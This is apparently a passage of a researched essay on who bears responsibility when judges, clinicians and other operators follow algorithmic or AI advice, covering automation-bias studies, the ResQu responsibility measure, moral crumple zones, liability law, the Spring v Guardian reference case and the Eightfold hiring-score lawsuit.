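Albright's explanation is that judges worry about their reputations. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, people can see the mistake. If the judge keeps a harmless person in jail, nobody can prove that it was one. In her model, a judge requires money bail when

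*p*_m × *c*_m > *p*_d × *c*_d

Here *p*_m is the probability that the defendant will commit a crime or miss court if released without money bail, and *c*_m is how bad that would be for the judge. *p*_d is the probability that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *c*_d is how bad that would be for the judge.

Suppose *p*_m is 15%, *c*_m is 10, *p*_d is 50% and *c*_d is 2. The left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1, so the judge requires money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If things go wrong, the judge can point to the recommendation, so *c*_m falls to 6. The left side is now 0.9, so the judge releases the defendant, although nothing about the defendant has changed.

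The results fit this model, but Albright didn't observe the judges' motives. The judges may have accepted the legislature's view of how much risk is tolerable, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. In another summary of the paper, Albright says more cautiously that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. This suggests that judges follow recommendations partly to protect themselves, though they might detain more people while campaigning whatever the algorithm recommends.

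A judge who follows a recommendation out of fear of criticism has no excuse if it turns out badly, because the judge had the same control over the decision and the same information about the defendant as before. In Kentucky the effect may still have been good, if this fear had previously led judges to jail people unnecessarily. But when the system recommends detention, the same fear can keep harmless people in jail. Albright mentions a Milwaukee case in which a man released on low bail killed someone, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. Other officials who heard about this would have had reason to follow the next harsh recommendation even if they thought it was wrong.

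### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The strongest evidence of automation bias comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
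| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got most of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in hospitals, because the researchers invented the suggestions and most hospitals wouldn't keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. But radiologists might catch an even smaller share of the errors from a system that is nearly always right, since they would have less reason to look for them.

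More recent trials use large language models, which can give reasons for a diagnosis as well as name it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. One group of doctors could consult error-free advice from a language model, and the other could consult advice with errors in it. The trial's registration, in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists 44 participants, who all had to be trained in using ChatGPT or a similar model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy. Those with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, and the rate at which they correctly identified the single most likely diagnosis was 18.3 points lower.

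AI-Rx presents this gap as the damage done by AI, but both groups had AI advice. Some of the gap may reflect how much good advice helped the first group. A trial would need a third group with no advice to show whether bad advice is worse than none.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds), while incorrect advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were on their own. The review adds that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often. They may also have the most to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a list of possible diagnoses from a language model significantly helped less experienced doctors but not specialists,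 and biased responses from the model removed much of the benefit.

Doctors can also benefit too little from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. Some of the doctors presumably didn't ask it the right questions or didn't believe its answers.

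Supervision seems to have worked better in a 2026 trial of AMIE, a medical language model, in heart care. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They caught these in most cases, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. The kind of error may explain the difference from the mammogram study. If AMIE reports a finding that isn't in a patient's scan report, a cardiologist can discover this by reading the report. A radiologist who suspects that a mammogram is in the wrong category can compare the category only with their own judgment of the same image.

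Baum and colleagues hope that explanations will help operators notice bad advice, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the study of rare blood diseases, prompting the model to reason further didn't repair the harm done by its biased responses. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that researchers have paid more attention to whether language models are right than to how their explanations affect doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

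This doesn't refute Baum and colleagues, because a language model's explanation may not give the actual reasons for its answer. But even an accurate explanation helps little if the doctor doesn't know enough to disagree.

### What excuses the operator and what implicates the institution

If most competent people make a mistake, that is evidence that it's hard to avoid. It isn't a complete excuse, since most drivers speed sometimes and could easily slow down. But the very experienced radiologists were presumably trying to read the mammograms correctly, and when the suggestion was wrong, more than half of their readings were wrong too. It would be harsh to blame one of them much for such a mistake, unless there was an obvious warning sign or the radiologist hadn't really looked.

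A hospital that relies on its radiologists to catch the system's mistakes has less of an excuse, because it can read the research. If a system makes 50 wrong suggestions per 1,000 patients and the radiologists catch half of them, about 25 patients will get a wrong result. If Thompson is right about foreseeable kinds of mistake, the hospital is responsible for deciding whether that number is acceptable and for what it does to reduce it.

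In Douglas County, the workers and the county were both at fault for how little the workers understood about the score. Some workers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials. But the county's training lasted only three hours and left out the technical details, so even a conscientious worker might not have known which records the model used. The workers have less of an excuse for questioning only the scores they disagreed with. If a team thinks a score is unreliable because the family has no history with the agency, it should think so even when the score supports its decision.

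Lack of time is often the institution's fault, but it doesn't always lead to deference. Utah's judges had no hearing and only a short file, and they still went against most release recommendations. An operator in a hurry may be as likely to rely on her own habits as on the recommendation. But haste does prevent her from checking it, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when a recommendation is harder to verify. So if a hospital gives a nurse five minutes to act on a score that would take twenty minutes to check, the hospital is largely responsible for her deference.

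Rules can also push operators towards agreement. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only if they overrode the recommendation, though a few words to a court officer were enough, so the rule gave them almost no excuse for agreeing. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score", and Melissa Beebe said that she could face discipline for a mistaken override. All three give operators a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the person concerned. Organisations can encourage resistance as well. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a 2023 study of judges who resisted a risk tool, stresses the influence of the organisations they worked in.

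Operators need to find out how earlier cases turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that people get better at judging their own accuracy and an AI system's if they learn the correct answer after each case. A nurse often doesn't learn whether an alert was right, because her shift ends or the patient moves to another ward. The hospital has the records and could tell her. If it never does, it can't reasonably expect her to know which new alerts to doubt.

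## How much operators control and how much they are blamed

If a nurse has no way to tell good alerts from bad ones, she adds little to the system's output, and it seems harsh to blame her as if the decision were entirely hers. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have proposed a way to calculate how much she adds, which would help in judging how harsh that blame is.

### Measuring an operator's contribution

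Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how far an operator's actions depend on something other than the system's recommendation. She contributes nothing of her own if the recommendation fully predicts what she does, and the contribution is all hers if it doesn't help predict her actions at all.

The measure uses entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an operator either acts or doesn't, and acts with probability *p*. The entropy of her choice, in bits, is

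H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 1 when *p* is 50%, as with a fair coin. It is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%, because then there is nothing left to guess. Let *X* be the operator's action and *Y* the recommendation. H(*X*) is your uncertainty about what she will do before you see the recommendation, and H(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once you have seen it. Her share is

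Resp = H(*X*|*Y*) / H(*X*)

Suppose a system flags 20% of the people it assesses, and a caseworker acts on 90% of the flagged cases and 5% of the others.

1. She acts on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% of all cases, so H(*X*) is about 0.760 bits.
2. In the flagged cases the odds are 90 to 10, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. In the others they are 5 to 95, which leaves 0.286 bits.
3. The average, H(*X*|*Y*), is 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.286, or about 0.323 bits.
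4. Resp is 0.323 / 0.760, or about 0.42.

If she followed the system more closely, acting on 99% of the flagged cases and 1% of the others, Resp would fall to about 0.11. The score is not the share of cases in which she goes against the recommendation, since the first caseworker does that only 6% of the time and scores 0.42.

The calculation assumes that the operator and the system behave consistently over time, so it doesn't allow for learning or fatigue. It also ignores time pressure. The score is an average over many cases, so a score of 0.42 doesn't mean that the caseworker was 42% responsible for what happened to a particular family. To predict a score before anyone has used a system, Douer and Meyer assume in their main application that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the system is, and has some information that the system lacks.

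Under those assumptions, the operator's share shrinks as the system improves. Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that classifies possible targets and lets a human approve or stop each attack. If the system is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, measured on a standard statistical scale, the human's share is below 20%, even though the human has the final word. They conclude that policies of keeping a "human in the loop" can be misleading.

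A rational operator should sometimes rely less on a system that is much more accurate than she is, if she and the people who set its threshold disagree about how bad each kind of mistake would be. A nurse who thinks unnecessary fluids are far more dangerous than the hospital assumed has a reason to reject more alerts, even if the system detects sepsis better than she does.

### Tests with students

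*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested these predictions on 60 students who played quality control workers in a factory. Each student had to decide whether a rectangle was a defective item. Defective items were longer on average, but some good items were longer than some defective ones. A red or green square showed how a system had classified the item. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one point for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

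Each student used two systems, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87%. Douer and Meyer also made the task easier for half of the students by reducing the overlap between good and defective items. In a second experiment, 30 students with the harder task used two versions of the more accurate system. One version weighted mistakes the same way the students' scoring did. The other gave so much weight to missed defects that it flagged 80% of all items, and about half of the flagged items were good.

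| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between the predicted and measured shares was 0.98, which shows that the two rose and fell together but not that they matched. When students with the hard task used an accurate system that shared their priorities, their measured share was more than three times the prediction. They overestimated their own eyesight, and their extra "responsibility" consisted mostly of interfering with the system. In the first experiment, they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the system.

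The students had a fairly good sense of how much they were contributing, but their ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had relied on it.

These experiments show that the model can roughly predict how much people will rely on advice in a simple task with immediate feedback. They don't test whether the score is related to blame. Douer and Meyer present it as a measure of causal responsibility, though they also hope it might influence how the law treats operators.

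### Why the score doesn't measure blame

A nurse who flips a coin to decide whether to give each patient fluids would score 1, the highest possible, because the alerts don't help predict what she will do. The formula counts everything the recommendation doesn't explain as the operator's contribution, whether it comes from judgment or luck.

Suppose a nurse examines every patient carefully and always agrees with the system because it happens to be right. She would have caught a bad recommendation, but her score is 0, the same as a nurse who approves everything unread. A nurse who always does the opposite of what the system recommends would also score 0, because you could predict her actions perfectly from its recommendations.

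The score also can't distinguish influence from agreement. Suppose a nurse never sees the alerts. She examines the patients herself, and because she looks for the same signs as the system, she treats 90% of the patients it flags and 5% of the others. Her score is 0.42, the same as the caseworker's, although the system had no effect on her. Such agreement happens in practice. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched about 70% of the recommendations that the judge hadn't seen.

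Douer and Meyer describe the score as the operator's *unique* contribution, which is fair if it means what she adds beyond what you could have learned from the system. But a person can be to blame for something even if she contributed nothing unique to it. If the system recommends a harmful treatment and a nurse who can see the danger gives it anyway, she can't defend herself by saying that she always follows its recommendations. She is also a cause of the harm in the ordinary sense, since the patient would not have received the treatment without her.

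The score is more useful to a hospital than to a court. If the nurses on a ward score close to 0, either the system is very good or nobody is checking it, and the hospital ought to find out which. The hospital shouldn't tell patients that a nurse's approval protects them until it knows.

### A control room in a cheese factory

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the measure to a real workplace, an Israeli dairy. Nobody's health was at stake and the advice came from a simple sensor, but the case shows how an operator can score low on the measure and still be heavily blamed.

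The dairy has 30 large milk containers. When a sensor indicates that one is empty, an operator in the control room presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and shows a full container as empty. If the operator trusts the reading, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. If he climbs up to check and the container is empty, the delay costs about 750 shekels.

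Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that 90% of the time they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. So even when an operator suspects a false alert, he has only about a 0.2% chance of being right. In that case, obeying the alert costs him an average of about 11 shekels in ruined milk, while checking costs about 748. The best policy is to press the button every time, and an operator who does so scores 0.

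Douer and colleagues then described some incidents to five employees. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor had filled a container about half an hour earlier and then left the control room. Among the five employees, the control-room operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker all considered him fully or almost fully responsible.

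In another incident, the operator suspected a false alert and went to check, but the alert was correct. Most of the employees thought he had acted properly, yet three still held him responsible for the delay. So an operator at this dairy could expect blame from some colleagues whether or not he trusted the alert.

Five people are too few to show how managers in general think, as Douer and colleagues acknowledge. The supervisor complained that the operator could have called him, an option the calculation leaves out. If a minute's delay costs 50 shekels, even a one-minute call costs more than the 11 shekels it would save on average. But that average applies only if the operator knows no more than operators usually remember. A full container lasts around four hours, so if he knew that someone had filled this one half an hour earlier, the alert was much more likely to be false and he should have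 checked. If he didn't know, it seems unfair to blame him for the milk.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people may wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. This can happen without anyone intending it.

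Elish studied high-profile accidents and their media coverage. Examples in a cur.at account of the research include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France Airbus in 2009. According to the account, the human looks like the weak link in such cases, and people can go on believing the technology is flawless.

An operator who receives advice differs slightly from a pilot whose aircraft is largely flying itself, because she takes the last step before the harm and often could have refused. A hospital can therefore easily say, truthfully, that the nurse gave the fluids, and it is harder to tell when blaming her is unfair. The term "moral crumple zone" implies that the blame is unfair, so anyone who applies it to a particular nurse first has to show that she had little control.

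Suppose a nurse under the rules Melissa Beebe described is sure that an alert is wrong but can't reach a doctor to approve an override, so she follows the protocol. If the treatment injures the patient, she is clearly a moral crumple zone. Adam Hart would not have been one if he had seen the dialysis catheter and given the fluids anyway. The pressure on him would have reduced his blame somewhat, but he knew about the danger and was able to refuse.

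Most nurses are probably somewhere in between. Like the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions, they don't deserve much blame for mistakes that most competent people would have made. But this standard works less well if a whole ward has become careless, because a typical nurse there would also miss mistakes that are easy to catch.

Blame can also be unfair when the operator deserves it. Suppose a nurse skips a check she had time for, and the hospital ends its investigation as soon as it discovers this. It never learns that the developer had received reports of the same error six months earlier. The nurse deserves blame for skipping the check, but she can complain if the hospital blames her for everything, and the patient can complain that nobody questioned the developer. If Blomberg is right that blame isn't a fixed amount to divide, the solution is to blame the developer too, without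 necessarily blaming the nurse less.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed amount. If the clinician's side pays all of it, the developer pays nothing. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, argue that English law makes this likely. A heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine, and they think that a clinician can draw liability away from everyone else in much the same way. (Lawton, who runs clinical AI for a group of hospitals in Bradford, lists being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.)

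Their argument, which describes the law as it stood in early 2024, goes roughly like this:

1. Guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a health professional to make the final decision, and says that the professional may be legally accountable for it.
2. To sue the developer under product liability law, a patient has to identify a defect in the system and prove it, which is difficult and expensive when nobody can see how the system works. Software that comes without hardware may not even count as a product.
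3. It is easier to sue over the clinician's negligence, because the clinician is closest to the harm and the patient needs less evidence.
4. The employer has to pay for its employee's negligence, so the patient can expect to get the money.
5. So patients will usually sue over what the clinician did, even if most of the fault lies with the system.

In theory the clinician could then ask the developer to contribute. But the clinician would have to prove the developer's liability, which raises the same difficulties, and the developer's contract may rule out a contribution.

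Lawton and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends when patients with diabetes should start insulin. A doctor may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. If she disagrees with a recommendation, she has the same problem as Herbert. Whatever she decides, there will be a record that she either overrode the system or abandoned her own judgment.

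A clinician can be harmed even when her employer pays the compensation. The employer is liable for her conduct only if she was at fault, so she has to go through a case about her own negligence. Clinicians involved in a medical error may also suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, and some have killed themselves. According to Lawton and colleagues, learning from a mistake often helps people recover from it, and that is hard when nobody can explain why the system made its recommendation.

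A more serious objection is that negligence law already protects people who behave reasonably. If a doctor follows a well-tested system and has no reason to doubt it, a court may well decide that she wasn't negligent, and then neither she nor her employer pays through this route. The patient might get nothing, but that is a separate problem. So even if clinicians are attractive people to sue, as the third step shows, they won't necessarily lose. The outcome depends a good deal on how judges and juries see a clinician who followed an AI system or overrode it.

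### Do people blame the adviser?

Several experiments have asked members of the public whom they hold responsible. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) used real cases from a Florida county, where a program called COMPAS scored defendants' risk of reoffending. In its main experiment on advice, 200 Americans each read about eight defendants. A judge decided on bail with advice from either an AI program or an experienced human judge, and always followed the advice. Participants learned whether the defendant reoffended, and rated the adviser's responsibility in several senses on a scale from −3 to 3.

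Participants blamed AI and human advisers to a similar extent. They were more inclined to say that a human adviser had a duty to protect the public or the defendant, and had the skills and authority to do it. Of all the statements about responsibility, they agreed most strongly that both kinds of adviser should justify their advice. AI advisers scored only 0.167 points lower than human ones on this statement. A risk score can't justify itself, so someone at the court or the developer would have to do it.

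Participants rated blame and liability lowest of all, for human advisers as well as AI, so the similarity between the two may partly mean that participants didn't much want to blame either kind of adviser. The results therefore don't show that people regard an AI adviser as a culprit. Lima and colleagues also didn't ask about the judge who took the advice, so the experiment can't show whether the operator gets less blame when the adviser gets more.

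*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) also asked about the human. It compared cars with and without AI in their warning systems. People shared responsibility between the driver and the system when it used AI, but not when it was purely mechanical. Both systems only warned the driver, so it's hard to see what could justify the difference. Perhaps the word "AI" suggests a mind. Both studies are fairly old for research on attitudes to AI, and Lima and colleagues' participants answered before ChatGPT existed.

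### Whether advice reduces punishment

Ratings cost nothing to give, so people may not mean them. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had participants pay to punish someone. People and GPT-4 first wrote advice in favour of a selfish choice or a generous one. Another 60 people then chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 and giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Only some of them read a piece of advice beforehand.

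Finally, 633 Americans learned what kind of advice a person had received and what that person chose. They could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the person, and each point they spent took away three of the person's points. The table gives the average number of points they spent on punishing people who chose selfishly.

| Advice before the selfish choice | Points spent on punishment |
| --- | --- |
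| None | 5.41 |
| Be selfish (from a human) | 4.35 |
| Be selfish (from AI) | 4.33 |
| Be generous (from a human) | 6.21 |
| Be generous (from AI) | 6.03 |

People who followed selfish advice were punished about 20% less than people who had no advice, and it made no difference whether the advice came from a human or from AI. People who ignored generous advice were punished about 13% more.

The evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0, where the person who chose is fully responsible, to 100, where the adviser is. When someone followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI one. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and Leib and colleagues describe this part of the study as exploratory. The scale also made evaluators split responsibility between the two parties, so they could not express Blomberg's view that both can be fully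 to blame.

The discount for following advice is hard to justify here. A person who keeps all the money knows what he is doing, and the advice gives him no new facts about who will lose by it. At most it makes the selfish choice more tempting. A nurse who follows a false alert has a much better excuse, because the alert misinformed her about the patient. If evaluators give a 20% discount for mere encouragement, they might well give a larger one for false information, but this experiment doesn't show whether they would.

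The AI's advice was only a partial excuse, and no better than advice from a human. This counts against the worry that people could escape punishment by getting an AI system to recommend what they already wanted to do.

### Overseers with fewer options

Operators also judge their own responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it considered unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

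Participants with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, but there was no significant difference between those with two options and those with six. Participants could also reject every action, so even the one-option group technically had a choice. Doing so wouldn't have saved the drone, and people did it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

Faas and colleagues draw the encouraging conclusion that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as some meaningful choice is left. But nobody could have prevented the last crash, however many buttons they had. People with two or more options apparently felt responsible because they had *chosen* something, and not because they could have saved the drone. (Some of them may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have avoided. The one-option group made fewer mistakes in the first nine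 situations, so it had less to feel bad about.)

This matters for the moral crumple zone because an institution could make its operators feel responsible just by giving them a second button. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". The OVERRIDE button in Australia's aged-care tool is one when the decision is about ongoing home support. An assessor who clicks ACCEPT and later learns that an old man went without help may feel guilty, but her guilt isn't evidence that she had any control.

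The participants weren't experts and the drone wasn't real, so a trained operator might feel differently. The study also measured how responsible they felt, which may not match how much others would blame them.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Jurors may decide who is to blame in an American malpractice case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with a hypothetical lawsuit about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some versions involved no AI. In others, an AI system had also examined the image and had either found the abnormality or missed it too.

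Mock jurors judged the radiologist more harshly if the AI had found what the radiologist missed. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports that 72.9% of jurors found against the radiologist in that situation. According to Penn State's summary of the same research, jurors were less likely to find against the radiologist if the radiologist and the AI had agreed. Bernstein says that missing something the AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

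Some of this blame is reasonable. A flag from a reasonably accurate system is evidence, and a radiologist who dismisses it without a second look has ignored a warning. But the radiologist may have looked carefully and still disagreed. Suppose the system flags 200 scans a year and only 20 show a bleed. The radiologist rightly dismisses 180 flags and wrongly dismisses one. The jurors hear only about the wrong dismissal, and in hindsight that flag looks like an obvious warning.

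Jurors need to know how often the system is wrong. Bernstein and colleagues told some jurors the error rates, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that this reduced the tendency to judge radiologists more severely when the AI had disagreed with them. This seems reasonable. The developer and the hospital are most likely to have these error rates, and a hospital that can't produce them leaves its radiologist in a worse position.

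The results resemble those of Leib and colleagues, although one study is about selfishness and the other about medical mistakes. In both, people who went against good advice were judged more harshly than people who followed bad advice. An operator who knows this has a reason to follow the system to protect herself, as Kentucky's bail judges may have done. A radiologist could do this by ordering more tests for patients whose scans she thinks are normal, which would burden the patients in order to protect her. A jury would also see a radiologist who followed the system's flags without thinking as safer than one who sometimes disagreed with them.

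A follow-up experiment suggests that jurors care about more than whether the radiologist agreed with the system. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions of the case, but the radiologist reviewed the scan once in one version and twice in the other. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after a single review, compared with 53% after two.

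This is closer to what the control and epistemic conditions require, because a second look is evidence of care, even though the patient in the story has the same brain damage with or without it. The size of the effect is still a little worrying, because a hospital could introduce a second review mainly to impress juries, and a tired radiologist could complete it without really reconsidering anything. AJMC (2026) adds that the study can't predict the outcomes of real trials, and that nobody knows whether a second review would help a radiologist if the AI had also missed the bleed.

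## What is owed to the person affected, and what that person answers for

When jurors decide whether a radiologist or an AI system failed a patient, they assume that someone owed the patient proper care. The radiologist obviously did, but it is less clear whether the company that built the system did, since it sold the system to a hospital and never met the patient. English judges faced a similar question about a human adviser when an insurance salesman sued over a bad reference.

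### The employer's reference

An employer who writes a reference advises another company on how to treat a third person. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Spring (A.P.) v Guardian Assurance Plc and Others* (1994). Graham Spring worked for a firm that sold Guardian Assurance's policies. In July 1989 a new chief executive, who didn't get on with him, dismissed him without explanation. Spring then applied to sell policies for another insurer, Scottish Amicable, and industry rules required it to obtain references. Guardian replied that his former superior considered him "a man of little or no integrity", and it also reported a serious case of mis-selling. Scottish Amicable turned him down, as did two other companies that received the same reference.

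The trial judge found that Spring had handled the sale in question incompetently but not dishonestly. Debra Lee-Moore, who compiled the reference, had accurately repeated what her sources told her, and the judge didn't think she was negligent. He blamed two of the sources, who sincerely believed their accusations but hadn't investigated them properly. An AI adviser can go wrong in the same way if it processes its data correctly but nobody has checked whether the data are true.

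Earlier cases allowed people to sue over careless statements that they had relied on to their detriment, but Scottish Amicable, not Spring, had relied on this reference. The Court of Appeal therefore decided that a referee owes the subject of a reference no duty of care, as The Independent reported, and that Spring could sue only for defamation or malicious falsehood. The House of Lords reversed this by four to one. According to LawTeacher's *Spring v Guardian Assurance*, Lord Woolf thought defamation law was inadequate because Spring would have had to prove malice, not just carelessness.

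The main argument against the duty was that employers would stop writing frank references. Lord Lowry answered that a careless reference will probably harm its subject, perhaps irreparably, while the loss of frankness is only a possibility, "a spectre conjured up by the defendants" (quoted by Lord Justice Rix in the Court of Appeal, *Cox v Sun Alliance Life Ltd*, 2001).

The Court of Appeal also held in *Cox* that a reference must be fair as well as accurate, so a set of true statements can breach the duty if together they mislead. The employer doesn't have to report everything it knows, but it should limit its criticisms to matters that it has investigated and has reasonable grounds to believe. Michael Cox had left Sun Alliance after 17 years with a settlement and an agreed reference. A personnel manager then told his new employer by telephone that there were doubts about his honesty, and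 implied that Sun Alliance had suspended him over bribes. The new employer made him resign. Sun Alliance had in fact suspended him because his staff had turned against him, and it had never put a charge of dishonesty to him.

This seems a good standard for AI advisers too. A developer whose system rates someone "high risk" should have reasonable grounds for the impression the rating will give, including evidence that it works for people like the person rated.

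It's less clear that the legal reasoning in *Spring* extends to developers. According to LawProf's *Spring v Guardian Assurance*, Lord Goff based the duty on the special knowledge that an employer gains from its experience with an employee. A software company usually has no such experience with the people its system scores. Morally, though, it would be odd if a company owed people less care because it knew less about them. It can foresee that a bad score will harm them, they can't protect themselves, and its customers pay for the product because they intend to act on it. The lack of a relationship does change how much the company has to investigate. It can't interview a million applicants, but it can test its system, check where its data come from and correct mistakes when people report them.

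### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The United States Congress dealt with a similar problem by passing the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. Despite its name, the act also covers reports on people's character or way of life that employers use in hiring. The *Kistler et al v Eightfold AI Inc complaint*, filed in a lawsuit over hiring software, recounts the history behind the act. In 1969 Senator William Proxmire described a company with files on 45 million people, which included notes on their drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, collected largely from neighbours. One speaker in Congress worried that computers would reduce a person's character to "impersonal 'blips'" and make him unemployable without his knowledge.

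The Act gives the adviser and the operator separate duties towards the person in the report.

| Party | Position under the Act |
| --- | --- |
| Agency that supplies the report | Must supply it only for permitted purposes, follow reasonable procedures to make it accurate, and investigate entries that the person disputes |
| Employer that uses it | Must get the applicant's permission, show them the report before rejecting them because of it, and notify them of the rejection |
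| Person reported on | May see the file and dispute mistakes, but has no comparable duties |

The US Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports* (15 USC 1681m) applies to any adverse action based "in whole or in part" on a consumer report, so an employer can't avoid the duty to notify the person affected by saying that a human made the final choice. The employer must also name the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency didn't make the decision and can't explain it.

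This arrangement would have suited Marek, the clerk who lost his job because a consultant blamed him for other people's mistakes. He could have asked the consultant to correct her facts and the manager to defend the dismissal. It works less well when the report is an unexplained score. The employer can tell a rejected applicant only what she scored, and the company that produced the score can truthfully say it didn't reject her. Both would have fulfilled their duty to answer for their own part, and she still wouldn't know what was wrong with her application.

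A right to correct errors helps more with facts than with predictions. An applicant can prove that she has eight years' experience rather than three, but she can hardly prove that she would have done well in a job she did not get.

### The Eightfold lawsuit

Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, on 20 January 2026. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", using their applications and outside sources such as social media. They say that employers typically look only at highly ranked candidates, and that applicants can't see or correct the information and may not know that Eightfold exists. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action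 Over Data Use* (2026), the platform also labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert".

The applicants argue that a score is a consumer report, so Eightfold should have followed the Act's procedures. They don't have to prove that the scores are biased or wrong. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, according to National Law Review. For 100,000 applicants with one violation each, damages would be $10 million to $100 million.

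Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that it isn't a reporting agency because it makes software that employers use internally.

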